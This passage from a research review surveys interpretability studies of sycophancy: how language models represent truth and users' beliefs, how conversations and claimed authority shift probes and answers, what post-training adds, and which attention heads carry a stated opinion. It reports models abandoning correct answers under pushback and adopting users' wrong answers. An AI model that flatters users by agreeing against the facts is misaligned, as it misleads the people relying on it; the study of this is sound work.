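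This shows that training on next-token prediction alone can produce a separate, causally active representation of each participant in an exchange, but not that chat models represent users this way. The agents also have no opinions that could be false, so the experiment can't test whether a network represents a participant's belief separately from the facts, or which of the two it would use to answer a question.

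A model also sees much less in real conversations. In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues removed one agent's outputs from the training data. The ideal observer needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because it could no longer keep the two agents separate, and the trained networks used more dimensions too. A chat model sees what the user types but not what the user has read, noticed or thought since the last message, so it may often lack the conditions that favour a neat division.

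Language models can track beliefs of this mathematical kind, at least about a single process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* reports that linear probes recover them from off-the-shelf models given a long sequence from a random process. But the researchers applied the probes only after the first 15,000 tokens and trained a new probe for each sequence. A user who mentions a mistaken belief in one sentence gives the model far less data.

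## Whether a conversation changes what the model represents as true

Most of the experiments so far test whether the model tracks what someone else believes, on the assumption that its own representation of the facts stays fixed. But a user's claims could change that representation. If a user insists that the answer is hydrogen, and the model's truth direction then scores "hydrogen" as true, a probe for the model's own view would give the same reading as a probe for the user's view, so researchers could not tell the two beliefs apart.

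### Truth directions and context

Researchers first found truth directions using isolated statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a direction fitted on some true and false statements also separated true from false statements about other subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how much of this the wording could explain. A word-only classifier trained on plain and negated statements about cities scored 50%, or chance, on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. The original probes had scored 96% and 99% in two Llama-2 models, so wording alone does not explain their accuracy.

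On another pair of datasets, a word-only classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because the order of numbers that makes one kind of statement true makes the other false. The probe on the smaller Llama-2 model scored only 7% on this test, so it may have relied on the same cue.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why truth directions form. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that can distinguish them can better predict the rest of a text. The researchers showed that a one-layer transformer trained on data with this pattern develops a truth direction. If large models learn a truth direction for the same reason, it exists partly because of how statements relate to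 the text around them, so a conversation might well affect it.

In 2024, Schouten and colleagues measured how much the surrounding text matters. For a claim h that follows a related claim q, they computed

premise effect = p(h after q) − p(h alone),

where p is the probability of truth according to the probe. If "the children are wet" scores 0.5 alone and 0.8 after "four children are playing in some water", the premise effect is 0.3. They also moved the model's representation of the first claim along the truth direction and looked at where the second claim then fell on it. The results suggest that the direction is part of how the model draws inferences from a text, as well as a record of the outcome.

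Context can also change the truth direction itself. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions fitted with and without context in four models. The two were almost perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in the middle ones. Context that conflicted with the model's stored knowledge changed the representation more than context that agreed with it. A user who states a wrong answer provides conflicting context.

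### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a truth direction through whole conversations. They mainly tested the post-trained version of Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and others were about the topic of a particular conversation.

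For each question, they ran the model once with "Yes" as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations at that word. They trained a linear probe on the generic questions, with no conversation beforehand, to predict whether an answer was factual. They then placed the same questions after a conversation and computed

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where the sum runs over the questions q, a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the other answer, and φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means that the probe tends to score false answers as more factual than true ones.

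In the first test, the user tells the model that today is "opposite day" and that it should reverse its answers. The prompt then gives two examples of reversed answers. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as intended. The margin shrank after the instruction and turned negative after the examples. A direction fitted on ethical questions reversed in the same way.

The probe may have learned to recognise the expected answer, as in Jayabahu's experiment with the secret bit. Without the game, the expected answer is always the factual one. This explanation is simpler and more plausible than a one-line game changing what the model represents as true.

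Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction, adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data. A probe that tracked only the expected answer would do badly on those examples. The refitted direction separated true from false answers whether or not the game was on, and they used it in the main experiments.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The researchers then replayed two existing conversations, giving Gemma the text as though it had written the assistant's side. One was a published exchange about whether the assistant is conscious. The other was a role-play in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

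In both cases, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic turned negative. Gemma's answers changed in a similar pattern:

| Questions | Conversation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Consciousness | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| General facts | Chakras | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | Consciousness | 90.0% | 86.7% |
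| The model's identity | Chakras | 90.0% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The consciousness questions are less clear-cut, because researchers disagree about the answers to questions like "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). Lampinen and colleagues treat "no" as the factual answer. The chakra questions have less ambiguous answers, and their margin reversed too.

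The change was limited to the subject under discussion. The margin for general facts stayed stable, which would not have happened if the conversation had scrambled the direction or if the model had started treating every statement in an unreliable text as false.

The reversal appeared as soon as the probe could decode factuality, around layers 24 to 26, and continued through the later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of context. Qwen3-14B reproduced the opposite-day result. It answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly before any conversation, so the researchers could not test it on the others.

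They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that finds a direction without truth labels by requiring opposite answers to get opposite scores. After a conversation, its directions usually did worse than chance on topic questions, and often on general facts too. The reversal therefore also occurs with probes trained without labelled answers.

### Scripts, arguments and stories

Gemma had not written any of the assistant's replies in the replayed conversations. To see whether this mattered, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. The topic questions reversed again. Having the assistant make certain claims in the conversation seems to be enough to cause the reversal, whether or not the model wrote them.

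In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious, and Gemma alternates between the two sides. After a few turns, the margin moved back and forth as Gemma switched sides, so it probably didn't reflect a lasting change of belief.

The researchers also partly reversed the effect of the chakra conversation by adding one exchange in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the assistant criticises them. This moved the topic margin back towards the factual answers, but not above zero. It also unexpectedly lowered the margin for general facts, though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

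Stories had a much weaker effect than conversations. When the user asked for a science-fiction story and the assistant wrote one about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin barely changed. A story about a conscious language model also named Gemma had more effect, but still far less than the conversations. That story and the consciousness conversation contain similar claims, so the presence of the claims in the text alone does not explain the reversal. It seems to matter that the assistant asserts them in its own voice.

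Conversations can also change the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues built a steering vector from activations just before the answer. With no earlier conversation, the vector made the model more likely to say yes. After the chakra conversation, it made the model more likely to say no to the chakra questions, but after the consciousness conversation it still made yes more likely. The vector comes from a different token position than the factuality probe, so this experiment doesn't show that the probe's direction causes the model's answers.

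### When the claim comes from the partner

In the chakra conversation, the assistant has already endorsed the claims over several turns, whereas in the helium example the user says "I believe the answer is (B)" before the model has said anything. The chakra results may therefore reflect the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies more than deference to the user.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, describes an experiment closer to the user's case. Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger (2026), in *Language Models Encode the Contextual Truth of Propositions*, had two language models work together on a task through dialogue and found that one model's assertion could shift the other's linear representation of whether a proposition is true. A partner's claim can therefore affect the representation that researchers would use to read the model's own view. But partners in a joint task usually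 have reason to trust each other, so the shift could be a sensible update.

Tran's own experiments test which part of a user's message influences the model. Tran put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly. Tran then continued each conversation with several alternative follow-ups. Each follow-up performed a speech act, such as asking again, agreeing or objecting, and some also supplied an answer.

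| User's follow-up | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Correct answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without giving an alternative | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and gives the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Supplying the correct answer corrected most errors, with or without an objection, while asking again or agreeing corrected almost none. In every full-size test Tran retained, across several open models and datasets, supplying the answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. Tran attributes most of the losses in the fifth row to the scoring method.

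Tran concludes that the model changes its answers because of the answer supplied, not the speech act. This is right about correcting errors but too strong for losing correct answers. Qwen lost 71 correct answers after pushback that offered no alternative, almost as many as after a stated wrong answer.

The model was also only slightly more likely to adopt a true answer than a false one. A plainly stated correct answer fixed 70% of its errors, and a plainly stated wrong answer overturned 65% of its correct answers.

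A bare statement of the correct answer corrected the model on 28.5% of all 200 questions, about the same as the 29.5% for "I think it's" followed by the answer. "I think you might be off", without the answer, did so on 4.5%. Correct answers also worked when they didn't come from the user's own knowledge. When the user passed on a retrieved sentence that contained the correct answer, four models fixed 67% to 76% of the errors that remained after one request to answer again, compared with at most 12% for the best retrieved sentence without the answer. A model can therefore adopt an answer because it is in the prompt, whether or not it represents anyone as believing it.

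### A probe that follows the answer

Tran also trained a probe on the model's first answers to predict whether they were correct. Tran then applied the frozen probe at each later turn to the last layer's activations, averaged over the words of the answer. If the probe's output measures truth, it should stay low when the model repeats a wrong answer.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose by an average of 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the user asked the model to answer again and the model stayed wrong. The reading also rose when the model adopted the correct answer and fell when persuasion made the model abandon a correct answer, but a truth probe would do the same. The evidence for a different interpretation is therefore the rise after repeated errors. Tran describes the probe as following the answer the model keeps.

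Tran first applied the probe to the same questions it was trained on, so this result needs a stricter test. In that analysis, the reading rose on repeated errors in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Tran then refitted the probe so that it never saw the test questions. The reading still rose clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.32, and it rose by 0.20 in Llama-3-8B after Tran removed repeated text from that model's answers. It fell in Mistral and Phi-4, changed little in Qwen2-7B, and rose or fell in Qwen2.5-14B depending on the user's message.

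The claim therefore holds for one model, with some support from a second. The analysis was also exploratory. Tran had preregistered two other hypotheses about confidence and persuasion, but one failed and the other was inconclusive.

A different measure suggests that the persuaded model still did not represent the user's answer as true. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B whether its current answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". When the user's wrong answer had replaced a correct one, this probability was on average 0.85 lower than for the original answer, so the model gave the user's answer and then rated it as probably false. This measurement covers only one model and one dataset. Other experiments test whether the truth can still be read from models' internal representations during sycophantic agreement.

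### Belief, role-play or the wrong label

These findings have three possible explanations. The conversation may change what the model believes, it may change only the role the model plays, or the probes may never have measured belief.

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. The rapid reversals in the two-sided argument support this view, as do the similar results for replayed and self-written conversations. A changed belief should also be hard to reverse, but one critical exchange undid much of the shift in the chakra conversation.

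*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests more directly whether playing a role changes what the model represents as true. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 figures from the past, ten of them real. For each figure, they wrote false statements that the person would have accepted, such as Darwin accepting that a luminiferous ether carries light, and false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Because both kinds are false, a difference between their probe scores would come from the role.

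A system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the conversation, was alone enough to make the model adopt the character's identity every time. Relative to the others, the statements the character would accept scored slightly higher on the truth probe than before, but they did not reach the range of true statements. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character had a similarly small effect, raising the accepted falsehoods by 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

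The model also abandoned these claims easily. The researchers had the fine-tuned model assert one, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It defended the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often backed down while still speaking in character.

Heavier training had a larger effect. Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of a character and then on the character's reflections about itself, raised the score by 0.12 and the defence rate to 62%. The largest shift in score came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. The score for claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. This kind of probe can therefore detect large changes,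 which makes the small effect of prompting more informative.

Two differences might explain why a role prompt had a small effect while Gemma showed reversals. First, "you are Darwin" makes the pretence explicit, much like the science-fiction stories that barely affected Gemma, whereas the chakra conversation contains no statement that the assistant is acting. Second, the role-playing study's probes score complete statements, while those of Lampinen and colleagues score the word "Yes" or "No", which is true or false only as a reply to a question and so may make the probe more sensitive to who is answering. Nobody has applied both probes to the same conversations.

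The probe may still track something other than what the model represents as true. Refitting on opposite day ruled out one alternative, that the probe tracks the answer an instruction calls for, but not all of them. The prompt marks what the model says on opposite day as insincere, whereas the assistant in the chakra conversation appears to mean what it says. A direction that tracked what the current speaker would sincerely assert would therefore pass the refitting test and still reverse over the conversation. Jayabahu found that even a direction fitted on both truthful and deceptive cases could fail when the task changed from reading a stated fact to inferring one.

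The role-play and mislabelled-probe explanations can also both be true. If the direction tracks what the speaker would assert, it should change when the speaker's role changes. A change of belief has the weakest support where only the conversation changes, although experiments with heavier training show that changing the model's weights can move the representation much further.

So when a model agrees sycophantically, a probe that classifies "hydrogen" as true would not show that the user had convinced the model. Researchers would need to train the probe on conversations in which the user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't, so that the truth, the user's claim and the model's reply differ often enough for the training data to separate them.

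## Who states the opinion, and what post-training changes

When a user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", the sentence mentions the letter B and attributes the belief to the user. If a model merely assigns higher probability to letters mentioned in the prompt, it should respond the same way regardless of who states the belief. Researchers can test this by changing who states it while keeping the letter fixed.

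Yao and colleagues did this with 13 versions of open models, from base models to final releases, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured how far a sentence moves a model separately from how firmly the model held its answer. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer a over the suggested answer x,

gap = log p(a) − log p(x),

and the push of a sentence is the gap without it minus the gap with it. A model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If the gap is 3 and the push is 2, the model keeps its answer, although the sentence has made x about seven times likelier relative to a.

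On the main benchmark, "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the answer is B, and between a third and three quarters of the effect of "I insist the answer is B". Much of what looks like deference therefore doesn't depend on anyone being said to believe the answer.

The rest of the effect depends on who states the opinion. In base models, a claim from a professor or the user multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7, compared with merely mentioning that answer. A claim from a stranger who is usually wrong added almost nothing. "I insist" also generally moved models more than "a professor insisted", so expertise alone does not explain the user's influence.

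### Seven models and a wrong opinion

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, compared how opinions from different speakers affect seven models of similar size, using MMLU, a benchmark of four-choice questions in 57 subjects. Before each question, the user wrote "I believe the right answer is" followed by a randomly chosen wrong letter. The models picked that letter 63.7% of the time on average.

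This average includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates sycophantic agreement. A model that ignored the user and guessed at random would still choose the user's answer 25% of the time.

In other versions, the user claimed beginner, intermediate or expert knowledge of a subject, or attributed the belief to someone else ("they believe"). The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer.

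| Model | Training | "I", beginner | "I", advanced | "They", beginner | "They", advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Post-trained | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Post-trained | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Post-trained | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Post-trained | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Base | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
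| OPT 6.7B | Base | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Falcon 7B | Base | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

Wang and colleagues found that "I believe" produced more agreement than "they believe" in every model at every level of expertise, by an average of 13.6 percentage points. The models' agreement therefore depends partly on who endorses an answer. The experiment can't show whether the models treat the user as more reliable than a third party or have learned to agree with the person they are answering.

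Wang and colleagues report that claimed expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model, and conclude that models ignore it. In their full results, however, agreement rose by 7.2 points in Pythia when the user claimed to be advanced instead of a beginner, and fell slightly in the other six models. When the belief was a third person's, expertise raised agreement in all four post-trained models, by 6 to 11 points, but had no consistent effect in the base models.

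The three base models agreed with the user at least as often as some post-trained ones, and Falcon agreed most of all, so high agreement doesn't require training on human ratings. But base models of this size and generation score close to chance on MMLU. They had little knowledge for the user's opinion to override, and choosing the only letter anyone had endorsed was a reasonable guess, so their agreement rates are weak evidence about sycophancy. The gap between "I" and "they" is more informative. It ranged from 5 to 22 points in these models, which suggests that pretraining alone can teach a model to treat the two differently.

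### Where the preference turns

To see where in the network the opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the post-trained Llama and Qwen models. They rescaled the four answer scores at each layer into a decision score,

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min + ε),

where l_x is the score of option x, l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the options score 1, 5, 2 and 3, their decision scores are 0, 1, 0.25 and 0.5.

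In Llama, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear advantage in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the model came to favour the user's answer if the user had given an opinion, and the correct answer otherwise. Despite the paper's title, the logit lens detected no strong lead for the correct answer that the user's opinion then overrode.

They also compared the lens's full set of token probabilities with and without the opinion, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

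D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)],

where the sum runs over tokens t. This stayed near zero until about layer 23 and then rose sharply, more so for "I believe" than for "they believe". Wang and colleagues infer two stages, a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in the model's representations. A single gradual change could produce the same pattern. The decision score stretches even a tiny lead to the full range from 0 to 1, while the divergence only becomes large once the probabilities differ substantially.

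The patching experiment doesn't establish where the opinion first takes effect, because it patched Llama at layer 32, its last. Inserting activations from the run without an opinion reduced agreement by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. The model computes its answer directly from the last layer's activations, so replacing them should change the answer regardless of where the opinion first took effect. Patching around layer 19 would have been a better test.

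Wang and colleagues argue that expertise has a weak effect because models don't represent it. When they projected the activations onto the main axes of variation, the averages for beginners, intermediates and experts nearly coincided (cosine similarities of 0.90 to 1.00), while prompts with only an opinion pointed the opposite way (−0.96 to −1.00).

The second result follows almost automatically from the first. This kind of projection subtracts the overall average, so the averages of four equal-sized groups must sum to zero. If three nearly coincide, the fourth must point in the opposite direction. The main axes also show only the largest differences between prompts, such as whether the user introduces themselves at all. A linear probe for claimed expertise would be a fairer test.

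### Students and physicians

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave three post-trained models medical licensing questions, each followed by a hint such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B". For each question, the suggested wrong answer stayed the same, but its stated source ranged from a first-year medical student to the physician.

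Accuracy fell further as the source's rank rose. The physician's hint lowered it from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The first-year student's hint had almost no effect.

The papers conflict over whether models represent authority, but their behavioural results are easier to reconcile. Joswin and colleagues point out that their sources hold recognised positions in the relevant field, and that the user reports the expert's view instead of claiming expertise. Any user can claim to be a professor, so there is reason to discount the claim. The third-person results from Wang and colleagues support this explanation, since expertise raised agreement in the post-trained models they tested.

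A physician's claim still has a much larger effect than anything Wang and colleagues found. Prompt order might explain part of the difference, because Joswin and colleagues put the claim after the question. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's claim from before the question to after it increased agreement in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. But order alone can't explain why a physician has more influence than a student when their claims appear in the same place in the prompt. Users can also sound like experts without claiming to be. Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi, in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, tested credentials separately from formal, expert-sounding language, and found that models often treat such language as a sign of truth.

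Joswin and colleagues also found that activations differed with the rank of the person giving the hint. At the layer where the hinted answer overtakes the correct one, the physician's hint shifted Gemma's activations more than the other hints did, and in a partly different direction. In Llama this happened at layer 17, close to the turning point that Wang and colleagues found in the same model.

Joswin and colleagues measured how a physician's hint shifted activations on each question. When they added that shift to the same question's activations without the hint, 63% to 82% of answers changed to the hinted letter. Adding the average shift across questions changed at most 7%. They conclude that the authority signal is specific to each question. But each shift also contains the hinted letter, which differs between questions, so averaging would largely cancel the letters and weaken the average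 shift even if authority had a direction of its own.

They also argue that the physician's hint erases the correct answer. Probes trained on unhinted runs to read the correct letter scored about 5% on the questions where Gemma had switched, below the 25% expected by chance. This could be the same problem as in Jayabahu's secret-bit experiment. If the model usually answered correctly in the unhinted runs, the probes may have learned to read the model's answer instead of the correct one. They would then fail on every switched question, even if the correct answer survived elsewhere.

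### Being addressed

A model may also agree because it is replying to someone. *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) studies "addressivity", the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's term for how an utterance is directed at another person. The paper looks for three cues: the chat format that marks a user's turn, an instruction to respond instead of continuing a text, and the pronoun "I" in place of "my friend".

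They searched for these cues with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector h as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set,

h ≈ Σ z_j d_j + b,

where d_j are the directions, b is a fixed offset and most of the weights z_j are zero. For each cue, they chose the direction whose weight differed most between texts with and without it. Removing these directions from the model's weights usually made it worse at working out whom the next message in a group chat was addressed to. Base and post-trained models were about equally good at this task before the change, so the ability to recognise an addressee seems to come from pretraining.

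Steering along the same directions affected sycophancy mainly in post-trained models. In Gemma-2-9B, it shifted sycophancy significantly as intended in 58 of 60 comparisons for the post-trained model and none of 32 for the base model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did so in 54 of 60 comparisons for the post-trained model and 4 of 32 for the base model.

The post-trained models often received larger steering vectors, which could explain part of this contrast. In Gemma, for example, the coefficient for one direction was 70 after post-training and 7 in the base model. Vector size can't explain all of the contrast, because the post-trained Gemma also responded to the pronoun direction at a coefficient of 5, while the base model barely responded at 7. The effects were smaller for facts than for social judgements. Under pushback, the post-trained Gemma abandoned 75.5% of its correct answers, and the best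 steering only lowered this to 73.2%.

In a test closer to a stated belief, the user gives a wrong answer as "I believe the answer is..." and asks "Am I right?" Sun and colleagues steered the base and post-trained versions of each model with the base version's direction for instructions to respond. "Yes" answers rose by 36.4 points in post-trained Gemma and by 2.5 in base Gemma. In post-trained Llama they rose by only 0.4 points, although its underlying scores moved towards "yes". Post-training therefore seems to connect an existing representation of being in a conversation to agreement, but the connection doesn't always change the answer.

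Sun and colleagues also post-trained two base models with the name "John" in place of "user" in the chat format. The 9-billion-parameter model then abandoned 55% of its correct answers when John objected, and 54% on average when people with other names did. They conclude that the presence of any addressee causes sycophancy. The experiment shows that the behaviour isn't tied to the name used in training, but it can't show that an addressee is the cause because it has no condition without one.

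### What post-training adds

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example replies. Preference training follows, often through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the model more likely to produce the preferred reply in a pair and less likely to produce the rejected one.

Yao and colleagues found that post-training mostly kept the order in which base models rank speakers. In the OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, it increased the extra push of a claim by a professor or the user from about one unit to between two and four. In Llama-3.1, that extra push stayed roughly the same. Post-training also made the models' leads for their own answers two to twenty times as large, so they changed their answers less often even when a claim pushed them just as hard. A model that rarely changes its answer can therefore still respond strongly to the user's opinion.

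This firmness helped much less after the model had already answered. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, post-trained models adopted the user's wrong answer 12% to 52% of the time when the user stated it before the question, but 61% to 100% of the time when the user stated it in reply to the model's answer. OLMo-2 gave up even its most confident answers.

The evidence is less clear on whether base models give in to pushback. Yao and colleagues found that they mostly keep their answers, and conclude that post-training creates the tendency to give in. But in tests by Sun and colleagues, the base version of Gemma-2-9B abandoned 58% of its correct answers, and Yang and colleagues measured rates of 59% to 78% in three base models under a series of escalating objections. The prompts may explain some of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues showed the base model sample conversations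 with a helpful assistant, so it may have been imitating how such assistants behave.

Models called "base models" can differ in how they were trained. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages from 10 families through training, testing 741 saved versions. They wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as the assistant's own answer, then measured how much more often the model reversed it after an opposing opinion than after a neutral message. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when developers added instruction data before post-training began. In Apertus 8B, the difference stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Between the base model and the final release, it typically changed by only 11 points, rising in some lineages and falling in others. Models may abandon a verdict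 the researchers supplied more easily than one they reached themselves, so these figures don't directly measure sycophantic agreement.

Preference training can strengthen agreement if the reward favours it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of this training, in which the probability of each reply y is multiplied by e^(βr(y)) and then rescaled. Here r is the reward and β sets how strongly training pursues it. If the base model agrees with a false claim with probability p, the new probability is

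p_new = p·m₁ / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀],

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) for replies that agree and replies that don't. If p is 0.2 and agreeing replies get three times the weight, agreement rises to 0.43. If p is 0, it stays at 0, so in this idealised setting preference training can amplify agreement but not create it.

Post-training can increase agreement with users even when no example rewards it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-3 7B with eleven kinds of challenge to a correct answer. The model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the assistant wrongly agreeing.

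The cause seems to be the models that wrote the training replies. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred reply and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which gave in to challenges far less often, wrote the rejected one. A model trained only on these pairs gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced this to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. The model therefore became more sycophantic without learning from human raters who enjoy agreement.

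This result depends on the training data. DPO slightly lowered the rate in Tülu 3 8B, whose developers used a wider mix of models to write the replies. Yang and colleagues also found a drop in this model under factual objections, from 50.9% to 45.1%, but its agreement with users' political and philosophical opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%.

The evidence suggests that base models already respond to an opinion stated in the prompt, and that preference training mostly changes how strongly they do so. It's still unclear how much base models respond to pushback.

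Post-training more clearly affects which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai tried to predict how much each released model would yield on each question, beyond what its behaviour without pressure would suggest. They scored each predictor on a scale where 0 is no improvement and 1 is perfect prediction. For opposing opinions in six models, the same model's DPO stage scored 0.85 to 0.98, the base model at most 0.15, and the best alternative model trained from the same base at most 0.44. Two models with the same base and similar average sycophancy can therefore yield on quite different questions.

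## The attention heads that carry a stated opinion into the answer

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to show that Llama's preference for the user's answer emerges between layers 16 and 19. Chen and colleagues studied the step before that, tracing how the opinion gets from the user's sentence to the position where the model picks an answer letter, and which attention heads carry it there. Their main results come from the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, and they repeated most of the tests on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

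### Three versions of one question

The questions come from 15 science, medicine and engineering subjects in MMLU. Chen and colleagues gave the model each question in three versions.

| Version | Opinion in the prompt | Helium's letter | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | D | D (helium) |
| Opinion | "I believe the answer is (B)" | D | B (hydrogen) |
| Label-swapped | None | B | B (helium) |

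The label-swapped run controls for the change of letter. Components that also matter in that run help the model answer questions in general, so they are poor candidates for carrying the opinion.

Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in the plain run and in every swapped version. For each of the three wrong options, they swapped its letter with that of the correct option, and separately swapped the texts, and the model had to keep choosing the right content. This excludes questions on which the model had merely memorised a letter. The experiments use only the 32.8% of remaining questions on which a wrong opinion changed Llama's answer. The results therefore describe what happens inside Llama when such an opinion changes its answer, and leave open what happens when its answer stays the same.

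### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen and colleagues measure recovery after a patch with the normalised logit difference, the share of the original preference that the patch restores. Suppose Δ, the score of D minus the score of B, is 5 in the plain run and −3 in the opinion run. If patching one attention head raises Δ from −3 to −2, the patch restores (−2 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.125 of the preference, and the model still answers B. If the effects of four such heads added up, patching all four would restore only half of the preference, but Δ would rise to 1 and the model would answer D.

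Chen and colleagues first patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. Inserting the plain run's activations into the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16, then restored more than 0.66 of the preference within two layers. The logit lens showed the same transition, with all four options near 0.25 until layer 16. Chen and colleagues conclude that Llama retrieves its answer from layer 17 onwards.

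In the opinion run, patching began to have an effect around layer 12. By then, the vector at the last token contained something that would push the model towards B, although no option was ahead yet. Chen and colleagues call this earlier step opinion registration. On their account, the opinion influences which option the model retrieves, so the model doesn't have to select helium first and then switch.

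### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues then patched individual heads. In the label-swapped run, the heads with large effects were all in layer 17 or later. The opinion run depended on those late heads and on a few heads several layers earlier. They call the ten strongest early heads "opinion heads" and the ten strongest late ones "answer retrieval heads".

Among the late heads, a head's effect in one comparison closely predicted its effect in the other (r = 0.85). Among the early heads, the correlation was only 0.26. This is partly because Chen and colleagues drew the line between early and late at the point where label-swap patching starts to matter. Early heads have little effect in that comparison by definition, which leaves little for their effects on the opinion run to correlate with. The better evidence is that some early heads affect the opinion run at all,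 since heads before layer 17 have little effect when the prompt contains no opinion.

Linear probes on each head's output gave consistent results. In the opinion run, the probes could read the user's wrong answer from the opinion heads with high accuracy, but not the correct answer. In the plain run, neither answer was easy to read from these heads. The output of the answer retrieval heads contained the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run, so these heads appear to carry whichever answer the model is about to give.

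These probes can't separate the user's letter from the model's because the two always match in the opinion runs, but the opinion heads act before any answer is visible. A stricter test would apply the same probes to questions where the model disagrees with the user. If the heads represent what the user believes, the user's answer should be just as easy to decode on those questions.

Replacing the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads with their outputs from the plain run cut sycophantic answers in Llama from 100% to 13.5%. Chen and colleagues also tried ablation, which sets a head's output to zero and so removes everything the head does, not only the part that depends on the opinion. Ablating one head made Llama answer correctly on up to 44% of the questions despite the opinion, and Llama never lost more than 6% of its correct answers in the plain run. Ablating a small set of heads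 removed most of the sycophancy with little further loss.

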